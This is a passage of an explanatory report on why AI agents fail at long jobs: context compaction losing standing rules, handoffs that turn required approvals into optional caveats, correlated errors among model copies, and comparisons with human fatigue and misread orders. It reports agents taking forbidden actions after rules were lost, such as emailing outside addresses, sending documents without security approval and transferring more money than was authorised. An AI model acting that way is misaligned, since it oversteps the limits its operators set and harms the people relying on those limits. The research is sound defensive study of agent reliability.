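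How many rules survive depends heavily on the test. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tried kept only 17% of rules on average. The researchers inserted invented rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and in one of the three sets, each history joined an average of 128 separate chats. A summariser might reasonably treat a rule from the first chat as out of date, although the inserted text said that the rule applied for the rest of the session. Most of the models were also small. But the artificial histories can't account for all of the loss, because no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules that people had written in real software requests. As in the real coding sessions, instructions about how to work were among the least likely to survive.

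### What agents do without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In one scenario, a company forbids emails to outside addresses. The agent reads this rule, works through a long series of routine tasks, then receives a request to email a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checks whether the agent tries to send the email. Chen tested seven models on nine such rules, with 189 episodes in each of seven conditions (1,323 in total).

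With the full history in context, no agent broke a rule. After a single compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

Agents obeyed the rule when it was still in their context. Three other models voted on whether the rule had survived in each of 81 compacted contexts. Agents violated it in none of the 18 episodes where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. In a test with GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced this to zero.

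Compaction mostly affected rules that appeared only in an agent's context. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Training already makes models less likely to break the general rules.

Chen also had each of three models continue from summaries written by the others. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent broke the rule:

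| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. GLM's results are good evidence for this. Every agent did well with GLM's summaries, while GLM itself broke the rule in about half its runs with any other model's summaries. But the agent still matters once the rule is gone from the summary. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude did. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

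Every episode ended with a request to break the rule, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the overall rate of 30% is not an estimate for everyday work. When the limit on summaries was cut from 300 words to 15, the share that included the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the share of runs in which agents broke it rose from 7% to 28%. However, real agents may go through many compactions, and in another test the rate of violations reached 78% after four.

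### Keeping rules out of the summary

Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness carries over unchanged. But users give many of their orders in conversation, so Chen proposes "pinning" those. The harness copies each rule to a separate list and inserts that list word for word into the new context after each compaction. In Chen's tests, the pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models.

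Pinning didn't make the agents refuse legitimate work either. In a test with three models, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing someone inside the company, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule only in their full history.

Rules must be identified before a harness can pin them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any rule it found to a list. The list contained more than 90% of the rules in all three kinds of history. The researchers then asked a model to choose between two next steps, one of which broke the rule. The share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Telling the summariser to look out for rules also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them on the joined-up chats.

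Pinning can't protect an understanding that nobody has put into words, and the list of pinned instructions needs to be kept up to date. If Yue had approved the deletions and a later compaction had dropped that approval, a pinned order to wait would make the agent ask for permission again, which is a nuisance but much less serious than losing an inbox.

### Summarising before the question arrives

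A standing rule is easy to single out because it will obviously matter later. For most other details, the summariser has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this as a game with two functions. The condenser, Cond, turns the history X into a message of at most B bits. A question q then arrives, and the interpreter, Int, has to answer it from that message alone:

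answer = Int(Cond(X), q)

The condenser never sees the question q, so the summary can't depend on it. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary size B for a given error rate equals the one-way communication complexity. This is the length of the shortest message that someone who knows only the history can send to someone who knows only the question, so that the second person can work out the answer. Mathematicians have already calculated this length for many kinds of question, and their results also apply to summaries.

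A summary of n unrelated yes-or-no facts needs n bits if the next question could be about any of them and the answer must always be right. Suppose an agent has checked whether each of three folders is safe to delete. There are 2³ = 8 possible results, but a two-bit summary can take only four values, so at least two results must share a summary. Those results differ on at least one folder. If the agent has only the summary when it is asked about that folder, it will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

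The researchers tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context and told the model it would later have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list. Its summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. Using those summaries, it answered between 50.5% and 55.5% of questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the whole list in context, it answered 2% wrongly.

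The theoretical limit explains only part of that failure. By the researchers' formula, even a perfect method would get about a quarter of the answers wrong with so few bits. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure that records approximately what is on a list, would get about a third wrong. Claude described the kinds of address on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and Canadian hockey sites, which was almost useless for identifying particular addresses.

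The theorem also can't explain why agents lose short rules. Its limit applies to large amounts of unpredictable detail, but Yue's order to wait was only seven words long, and almost any summary has room for that. A summariser that drops such a short rule has made a poor choice about what to keep.

The proof covers a single compaction and assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary. For repeated compaction, Tirmazi and colleagues argue informally that each new summary comes from the previous one, so it can lose more of the original history but can't recover anything. They leave open how quickly the errors grow. The argument assumes that the lost information doesn't come back some other way, for example because the user repeats an order or the agent opens a file.

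### Does a copy on disk help?

Agents often keep a full transcript in storage. The theorem assumes that an agent depends on its summary alone, which isn't true of an agent that can read its transcript. For the work itself, files seem to make up for most of what a summary leaves out, which is probably why Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however often they compacted.

Salle and colleagues tested this more directly. Before each compaction, the harness saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. When the task was to reproduce papers, this made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores measure how well the agents did the task, so they don't show whether the file helped them keep to their rules. But if an agent's summary describes the job as deleting old emails, the agent has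 no reason to search the file for an order to wait.

The harness could instead have the model write each summary from the full transcript. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. They reject doing this for every new question, but doing it once per compaction would be far cheaper, especially with a shorter summary. However, a very long job can produce more history than current models can read at once. A run with 28 compactions at 160,000 tokens, for example, produces roughly four million tokens.

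### Passing on unfinished work

In a handoff, one agent or session writes a message and another continues the task from it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Cemri and colleagues that attributed a large share of failures in multi-agent systems to information that agents lost or misread between them. Perez and colleagues studied how a text drifts when models retell it one after another, in a version of the telephone game. A model in that game starts with the whole text, but an agent handing over an unfinished job also has to pass on what it has worked out for itself.

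To measure that, Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, which the player has to discover by trial and error. Each attempt earns a score from 0 to 5 and starts from a different layout, so it helps to know a rule rather than remember a sequence of moves.

Liu compared one agent that played a game eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played once. Each agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters from the one before. The game's designers could state all the rules within that limit. These are the average scores, with the middle two columns covering the fifth to eighth attempts:

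| Model | No information | Chain with notes | One agent, full history | Given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

Every model did worse in a chain. For most of them, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

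To find the cause, Liu ran two more kinds of chain. In one, each agent received the complete record of earlier attempts instead of a note. In the other, each agent still received a 300-character note, but its writer could consult the complete record. If M is the single agent's score, F the score with the full record, C the score with notes written from that record, and R the score with ordinary notes, then

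M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The terms on the right are the losses from changing agents, from shortening the record once, and from writing each note from the previous one. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the scores were 4.24, 4.29, 3.47 and 1.65. The three losses were therefore −0.05, 0.82 and 1.82, so about 70% of the total loss of 2.59 came from writing each note from the previous one.

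Selecting the ten worst games may exaggerate that share, because the ordinary chain may have done badly in some of them by chance. Across all 56 games, notes written from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61%. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, such notes recovered only 40% of the loss on its ten worst games.

A fresh agent given the complete record did about as well as the agent that had played all the earlier games, and slightly better with GPT-6 Astra. This supports part of the case for copies, because a firm can replace one agent with another in the middle of a job if it can pass on the whole record.

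The notes preserved conclusions well but did little to help agents reach new ones. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. When a note lacked a rule, the next one added it only 14% of the time. Liu attributes this to some rules becoming clear only after several attempts. An agent that sees a lamp blinking may leave this out of its note because it doesn't yet know that the blinking matters, so the next agent can't compare that observation with its own.

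Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Allowing longer notes helped much more. On the ten worst games, raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83, perhaps because the notes then had room for observations that nobody could explain yet. These are small, artificial games, and Liu doesn't claim that the losses would be the same size in real work. A lack of understanding also can't explain every lost instruction, since the agents that rebuilt programs had read their three rules in plain words at the start.

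### When a rule becomes a remark

A handoff can also mention a rule but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company must get security approval before it sends a document to an outside firm. One agent correctly reports that the approval is missing, but the handoff then describes it as a formality that someone can complete later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

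Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of handoff in 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. When the handoff stated the rule directly, no agent chose a forbidden action. When handoffs left the next agent to resolve the missing approval, 76.7% no longer presented it as a reason to stop, and agents chose the forbidden action in 60.8% of episodes. Passing the information through several summaries weakened 97.2% of handoffs but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%.

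The researchers designed these handoffs to stress-test the rule, and they told the receiving agents that they didn't have to stop for a mere caveat. The results can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but they show that a supervisor who only checks whether a handoff mentions the approval could miss the problem.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened the rule. Without repair, agents chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added four things: an instruction to stop, the missing requirement, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. In a related test, the instruction to stop alone cut the rate from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement cut it to 73.4%.

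Telling the receiving agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%. But this didn't change the handoff, so another agent that received it without that instruction could still treat the missing approval as a formality.

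## Do identical copies make the same mistakes?

Most of the tests so far measure how often an agent fails. A firm that runs many copies also needs to know whether they fail on the same orders. Suppose it sends every order to 1,000 copies of a model, and a copy misreads 5% of orders on average. If the errors are independent, about 50 copies misread each order. If the errors are fully shared, all 1,000 copies misread the same 5% of orders and read the rest correctly.

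The average is 50 misreadings per order in both cases, but the risk is very different. A manager can plan for 50 mistakes among 1,000 workers, for instance by having others redo a sample of the work, but when all 1,000 make the same mistake, none of them has done the job correctly.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. If n copies each fail with average probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

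√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

With 1,000 copies and a 5% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of copies that fail on an order is about 7 when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 218 when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 69, so even a weak tendency to fail on the same orders matters a lot in a large group.

### Where scattered errors come from

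Even copies with the same context make different choices, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gives "repair" a 60% probability and "delete" 40%, about 400 of 1,000 copies will delete. Copies also make different choices because their contexts differ, such as when one has been correcting records all morning and another has been deleting files.

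The servers add a little more variation because the number of requests they are handling affects the rounding. Thinking Machines found that the same multiplication gave exactly the same digits 1,000 times in a row, and concluded that the main cause is not the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which engineers often blame.

Removing this randomness makes the copies agree, whether or not they are right. With the temperature at 0 and a fixed order of addition, all 1,000 copies with the same context would choose "repair" in the example above, reducing the number of mistakes from 400 to zero. If the model had given "delete" a 60% probability, all the copies would delete, raising the number of mistakes from 600 to 1,000.

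### Succeeding every time

An average success rate can't distinguish scattered errors from shared ones, so researchers repeat each task. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure that counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. An older measure, common in tests of programming, asks whether at least one of k attempts succeeds. If θ is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then

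all-k rate = average over tasks of θ^k

any-k rate = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − θ)^k

Suppose two agents each succeed on half of their attempts. The first always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its all-k rate (the share of tasks where all k attempts succeed) and its any-k rate (the share where at least one does) are both 50% for any k. The second has a 50% chance of success on every task, so with eight independent attempts its all-k rate is 0.4% and its any-k rate is 99.6%.

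Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried every task 20 times. Software checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had. These are the results for five of the models, with the last three columns giving numbers of tasks:

| Model | Average success (%) | Succeeded all 20 times | Mixed results | Failed all 20 times |
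|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average, but a firm using them would see very different patterns of failure. Astra either succeeded every time or failed every time on about three quarters of the tasks. Kimi managed almost every task at least once but rarely repeated its success 20 times. The published standard errors imply that when one Astra run fails a task, a second run would succeed only about 9% of the time, compared with about 30% for Kimi.

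Faulty tasks can't explain most of Astra's repeated failures, because Kimi solved at least 116 of those 147 tasks at least once. Some of the scatter comes from the simulated user, a language model whose wording varied from run to run and so gave the agents slightly different contexts.

In other tests, even strong models often gave different results when they repeated a task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored an agent's consistency as the average of (2θ − 1)², where θ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Consistency was low for every model, even the newest. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action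 but in a different order.

The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, so random sampling by the agent can't explain the variation in those models' results. An agent that fails every task every time would score a perfect 1 on this measure, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well.

### The same wrong payment

Copies that all fail a task may still fail in different ways. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) ran four recent models eight times on each of 50 tasks at two simulated banks and examined what the agents did. In 25 of the tasks, the agent received one message and then worked alone. GPT-6.1 Sol completed eight of these tasks on every attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 six, Grok 4.7 one and Gemini 4 Argon none. Gemini's average success rate was nevertheless 38.5%, close to Opus's 42%.

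In one of these tasks, three partners were dividing assets that included $40,000 in cash and a $275 debt owed to them. All eight Gemini attempts and seven of the eight Grok attempts apparently left out the debt. All 15 made the same payments, giving one partner $165 too much and the other two $96.25 and $68.75 too little. The payments still added up to $40,000, so a supervisor who checked only the total would have approved them. Opus and Sol got the division right in all 16 attempts.

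Other mistakes were common to all four models. In 27 of 32 attempts at a task about returned goods, the agents deducted the processing fees from the customer's refund and then charged the same fees again. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up exactly $344.20 short. A bank that asked a second company's model to check the first model's work would probably have received the same wrong answer.

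*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work, also found recurring failures. In one category of task, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts.

In some Bank-World tasks, identical copies made different errors. In a task about the sale of a truck, the customer wanted to keep part of the proceeds for payroll and put the rest towards a credit line, but hadn't said how much the payroll needed. Sol had to divide $10,105.91, and in two of its eight attempts it did so as the customer wanted. Of the others, one put $10,000 into the firm's operating account, one put everything towards the credit line, and one left the money where it was. In one attempt at another task, Gemini saw that a revised payment was still awaiting approval and transferred $51,800 anyway, when only $43,650 was authorised. In another attempt, it waited for the approval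 and then also transferred $51,800.

These cases suggest that copies make the same mistake when a calculation has one tempting wrong method, and different mistakes when the order leaves a choice open. This is a guess based on only a few cases. If it is right, a vague order would produce many different errors across a firm, while many copies would make the same error if a precise order had a pitfall that was easy to miss.

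### How much of the error is scattered?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error directly. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, like "a hot mess". They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it is the consistent part of the error. Variance is how much the answers differ from run to run. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance as a share of total error.

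Their coding experiment gives the clearest example. Give each run a 1 if its program passes a certain software test and a 0 if it fails. If a share θ of the runs pass, the average squared error is 1 − θ, which splits into

1 − θ = (1 − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)

Dividing the second part by the total gives θ, so if 30% of runs pass the test, 30% of the error is scattered. Over many tests, the scattered share is roughly the chance that a second copy would pass a test the first had failed. The estimates above of 9% for Astra and 30% for Kimi correspond to this share.

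Hägele and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family answer most questions at least 30 times. The scattered share of the models' errors rose as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median had more scattered errors, although their accuracy was about the same. However, raising the models' reasoning budget slightly reduced the scattered share for every model except Sonnet 4.

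Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both consistent and scattered, but which type fell faster depended on how hard the questions were. On easy questions, scattered errors fell faster, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistent errors fell faster, so scattered errors made up a larger share of those that remained, though this trend was noisy.

The study drew heavy criticism. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM argues that the researchers stressed the few cases in which larger models became less consistent. RobertM also objects that the measure rates a model that is almost never wrong as very incoherent if its rare errors are random, but rates a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. The coding example supports this objection, because a model that improves from passing a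 test 20% of the time to 80% also raises its scattered share from 20% to 80%, though few people would call it less coherent.

Members of the team conceded in the comments on RobertM's post that their wording had caused confusion, and revised the blog post that accompanied the study. They maintained that the link with length was "extremely robust". Better accuracy can't explain that link, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took more reasoning.

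*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers a different explanation for the result on length. A long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, so the scatter may come from the questions rather than the models. That would weaken the study's conclusions about how AI systems behave in general, but it matters less to a firm of copies, which would get scattered answers to long problems either way. According to *The "Hot Mess" Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, the measure also combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

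The models in the study are now old, and long jobs don't always produce errors that vary from run to run. Astra's failures on the office tasks were mostly repeatable. A firm therefore can't predict from a job's length alone which kind of error it will get, and would have to run its own tasks several times to find out.

### Mistakes that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, so a firm that mixes models from several companies may still get shared errors. On one collection of tests, two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Pairs of more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

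Some agreement would happen by chance, because a multiple-choice question has a limited number of wrong options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) took this into account. It examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. A few of these questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

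Both studies cover older models that answered questions but took no actions. The duplicate fees in Bank-World are more recent evidence that agents from different companies can make the same mistake. Mixing models can still help, because two of the partner models always solved what the other two almost always got wrong.

### Can copies check one another?

The usual way to use spare copies is to give several of them the same question and take a majority vote. Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if two or three copies are. With independent errors, the chance of that is

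3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three copies each err on 10% of questions, and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If the copies always give the same answer, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. If they always give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the rate is 6.4%.

Voting can also fail when the copies choose independently, if some questions are much harder than others. Suppose each copy is always right on 80% of questions and wrong half the time on the rest. The average error rate is again 10%, and so is the majority's, because the majority is also wrong half the time on the hard questions. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on a question, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

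Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. They add that averaging is hard to apply to actions because an agent often can't undo them.

Comparing copies can still reveal errors they don't share before anyone acts on them. In the example with independent errors, the three copies disagree on 27% of questions, which a person could then review, and all three are wrong on only one question in 1,000. If the copies share all their errors, they never disagree, and one answer in ten is wrong. A manager who sees three matching answers can't tell which case applies without knowing how often the copies have been wrong together before.

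Shared errors are at least easier to find in advance. If every copy misreads a certain order, a single trial run with a known correct result exposes the problem. If each copy instead has a 5% chance of misreading it, 20 trial runs have about a 36% chance of missing the problem.

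## How closely do these failures resemble human fatigue, confusion and misunderstanding?

People often call a failing agent tired or confused. Those words suggest remedies, rest or a clearer explanation, that will not help if the agent's failure only looks like the human one. Agent failures can be compared with good measurements of how people fail on long watches, without sleep and at shift changes, and with good records of misread orders. Misread orders are the closest match, and the comparison with fatigue is mostly misleading.

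### Long watches

In the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes his test, in which people watched a pointer move round a plain white surface one step per second and had to report when it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes.

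People's accuracy at detecting targets fell by about 10% within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the final loss came in the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another version of the test, people were also waiting for a phone call. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and they immediately caught more skips. In a third version, a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, where the instructions called for extra alertness, but this made no difference. Both were prompts to pay more attention, so the call may have worked only because it interrupted the watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call as an interruption and add that telling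 people how well they were doing also reduced the decline.

A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them apart from other events, or may have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these. It treats each event as leaving an impression of some strength, which the watcher reports if it exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is

d′ = (average strength for signals − average strength for other events) / standard deviation

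Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold is halfway between the two averages. The watcher catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm at 16% of other events. If d′ falls to 1.5 because signals leave a weaker impression, the watcher catches 69% and raises as many false alarms as before. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation instead, the watcher also catches 69%, but false alarms fall to 7%. With d′ and the threshold unchanged, a watcher who looks away 18% of the time would catch 69% too, with false alarms at 13%.

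Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens on a long watch. Klein and Feltmate report that recent work has challenged the idea that sensitivity falls. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues write in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that there is still no unified theory of the cause.

When Qwen3.5, working as a search agent, summarised its history sooner, it gave up or made uncertain guesses far less often but found barely any more answers. The long history seems to have affected whether it kept searching more than how well it searched.

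### Lack of sleep

Researchers often compare the effects of sleep loss with those of alcohol. In a report for the Australian government, Williamson, Feyer and colleagues used blood alcohol levels of 0.05% and 0.1% for this comparison. They concluded that sleep loss that impairs people as much as alcohol does may well have a similar effect on crash risk, but that this link needs more research.

In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, people drove a simulator when rested, when drunk and when sleep-deprived. They took 0.63 seconds longer to brake and change lanes when sleep-deprived than when rested, and 0.12 seconds longer after alcohol. Drivers who felt more impaired generally were more impaired. But coffee made the sleep-deprived drivers feel better while their driving got worse.

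### Is a long context like a long day?

A tired person and an agent with a long context can both become less accurate as a job goes on, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Tired or bored person | Agent with a long context |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Lack of sleep, or a long stretch of monotonous watching | The length, order and content of the text in view |
| Onset | After minutes of watching or many hours awake | After an amount of text that varies with the model and task |
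| Warning signs | Slower reactions, often a feeling of tiredness | Sometimes doubt in the written reasoning, often none |
| Recovery | Rest, sleep or an interruption | A fresh or shorter context, at the price of forgetting |
| Spread | People tire at different times | Any copy with the same context has the same weakness |

An agent does not recover during an hour's pause as a tired person might, because the harness sends the model the same text when work resumes. Handing the work to a fresh model may not help either. The new model may take on the faults in the old context, whereas a rested person can read a tired colleague's whole file without becoming tired. When Qwen3-235B was given the history of a weaker model that had drifted from its goal, it continued to drift.

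Interruptions also affect people and agents differently. A phone call helped Mackworth's watchers, but an unrelated conversation in the context lowered every model's score on the simulated shop test. An agent can't recover by switching to another subject, because the new material is added to what is already in its context.

Waiting is harmless to an agent as long as nothing enters its context. But a harness that read Mackworth's clock every second and kept each reading would add 7,200 entries in two hours, nearly all of them uneventful. The agent's failure resembles the human one here because people's performance also declines more when uneventful moments come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. The resemblance doesn't show a common cause, but it gives engineers a reason to test monitoring agents over long periods and to discard routine readings.

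In an experiment that *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes to Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, performed steadily throughout the watch. By contrast, ordinary models in the running-sum test became less accurate as the turns went by, even when their earlier answers were all correct.

Agents can still learn during a job if their history contains something worth learning. In Liu's games with hidden rules, agents that kept their full history did much better than fresh ones with no information. A person would keep much of that skill after a night's sleep, but the model's weights haven't changed, so it keeps only what its next context contains.

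### Changing shifts

When one hospital doctor passes patients to another, the exchange is closer to an agent's handoff. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes an attempt to improve these handoffs in nine hospitals. Junior doctors learned a standard format called I-PASS, which covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions and plans for what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then restates the main points.

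Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before. But the study compared results before and after the change, without random assignment, and the programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so the format may account for only part of the improvement.

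Better handoffs don't always measurably benefit patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reported notable improvement in eight of nine parts of the handoff after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly.

Doctors and agents lose information in similar ways during handoffs. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, gives an invented example based on documented hospital failures. One doctor suspects internal bleeding but tells the next only that the patient has "some abdominal discomfort", which the second doctor takes for ordinary pain after surgery. The handoffs that turned a missing security approval into a formality also mentioned the problem but not how serious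 it was. In both cases, the receiver has no obvious sign that anything is missing.

Recovering from a bad handoff can be easier for agents than for people. A doctor can phone a colleague who has gone home, but the colleague may have forgotten the detail, whereas a harness can save the complete record. In Liu's games, a fresh agent with that record did about as well as the agent that had played all the earlier rounds. But a bad handoff can spread further among agents if a lead agent sends it to hundreds of helpers.

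### The order at Balaclava

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops captured several British guns on a ridge near Balaclava. The British commander, Lord Raglan, was watching from high ground and ordered the cavalry to "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". According to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Balaklava*, the cavalry commanders could not see what Raglan saw and were unsure which guns he meant.

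Hibbert (1961), in *The Destruction of Lord Raglan*, describes what happened next. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, could not see the captured positions from the plain. He thought the order useless and dangerous, and asked Captain Nolan, who had brought it, which guns to attack. Nolan, who despised Lucan, flung out an arm and replied, "There are your guns!" The only guns in sight were a Russian battery at the far end of a valley, with more artillery on both sides. Lord Cardigan, the commander of the Light Brigade, pointed out the danger. Lucan answered that they had no choice but to obey. The charge left around 260 of the brigade's 673 men dead or wounded, by the museum's count.

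Accounts differ on whether Lucan demanded further instructions. Austin writes that he did not, and that the cavalry had already refused an earlier spoken order to retake the guns. If Lucan did ask and received a useless answer, encouraging officers to ask questions would not have helped.

The order had an obvious meaning from where Raglan stood. An exact copy of Raglan on the plain would have seen the same valley as Lucan, and might well have chosen the same battery. The misunderstanding came partly from the order itself and partly from the difference between the two views. Neither cause requires a body, so software agents can misread orders in the same way. The agents that received orders about "the old one" when they could see several candidates were in much the same position as Lucan.

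Misreadings start and spread in similar ways among people and AI agents. Either can misread the first order of the day, before a person has stood a long watch or an agent has built up a long context. At Balaclava, one man's misreading sent a whole brigade down the wrong valley because the others had to obey. In a firm staffed by copies of one AI, every copy can make the same mistake without any chain of command, if each receives the same vague order in the same context. Cardigan, who led the brigade, at least saw the danger and objected, but his objection didn't change the order.

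Rank and temper made Lucan's mistake harder to correct. Agents have no feud with the person who sends an order, but in UnderspecBench they still acted on most of the orders with the vaguest targets. Lucan thought the attack made no sense, which was a sign that he had misread the order. Agents seem to make little use of such signs, since they acted about as often when a mistake would be irreversible as when it could be undone.

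A misunderstanding is hard for both people and agents to correct once the action has begun. Hibbert describes Nolan galloping in front of the brigade, apparently to warn it that it was going the wrong way, before a shell splinter killed him. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 documented incidents involving AI agents. Theories of how people repair misunderstandings in conversation assume that a speaker can correct a remark, but an agent may already have changed somebody's files or accounts. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred both when users took part in each step and when agents worked largely alone, but the two situations differed in what the user could still see, stop or undo.

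### Unclear intentions and unclear words

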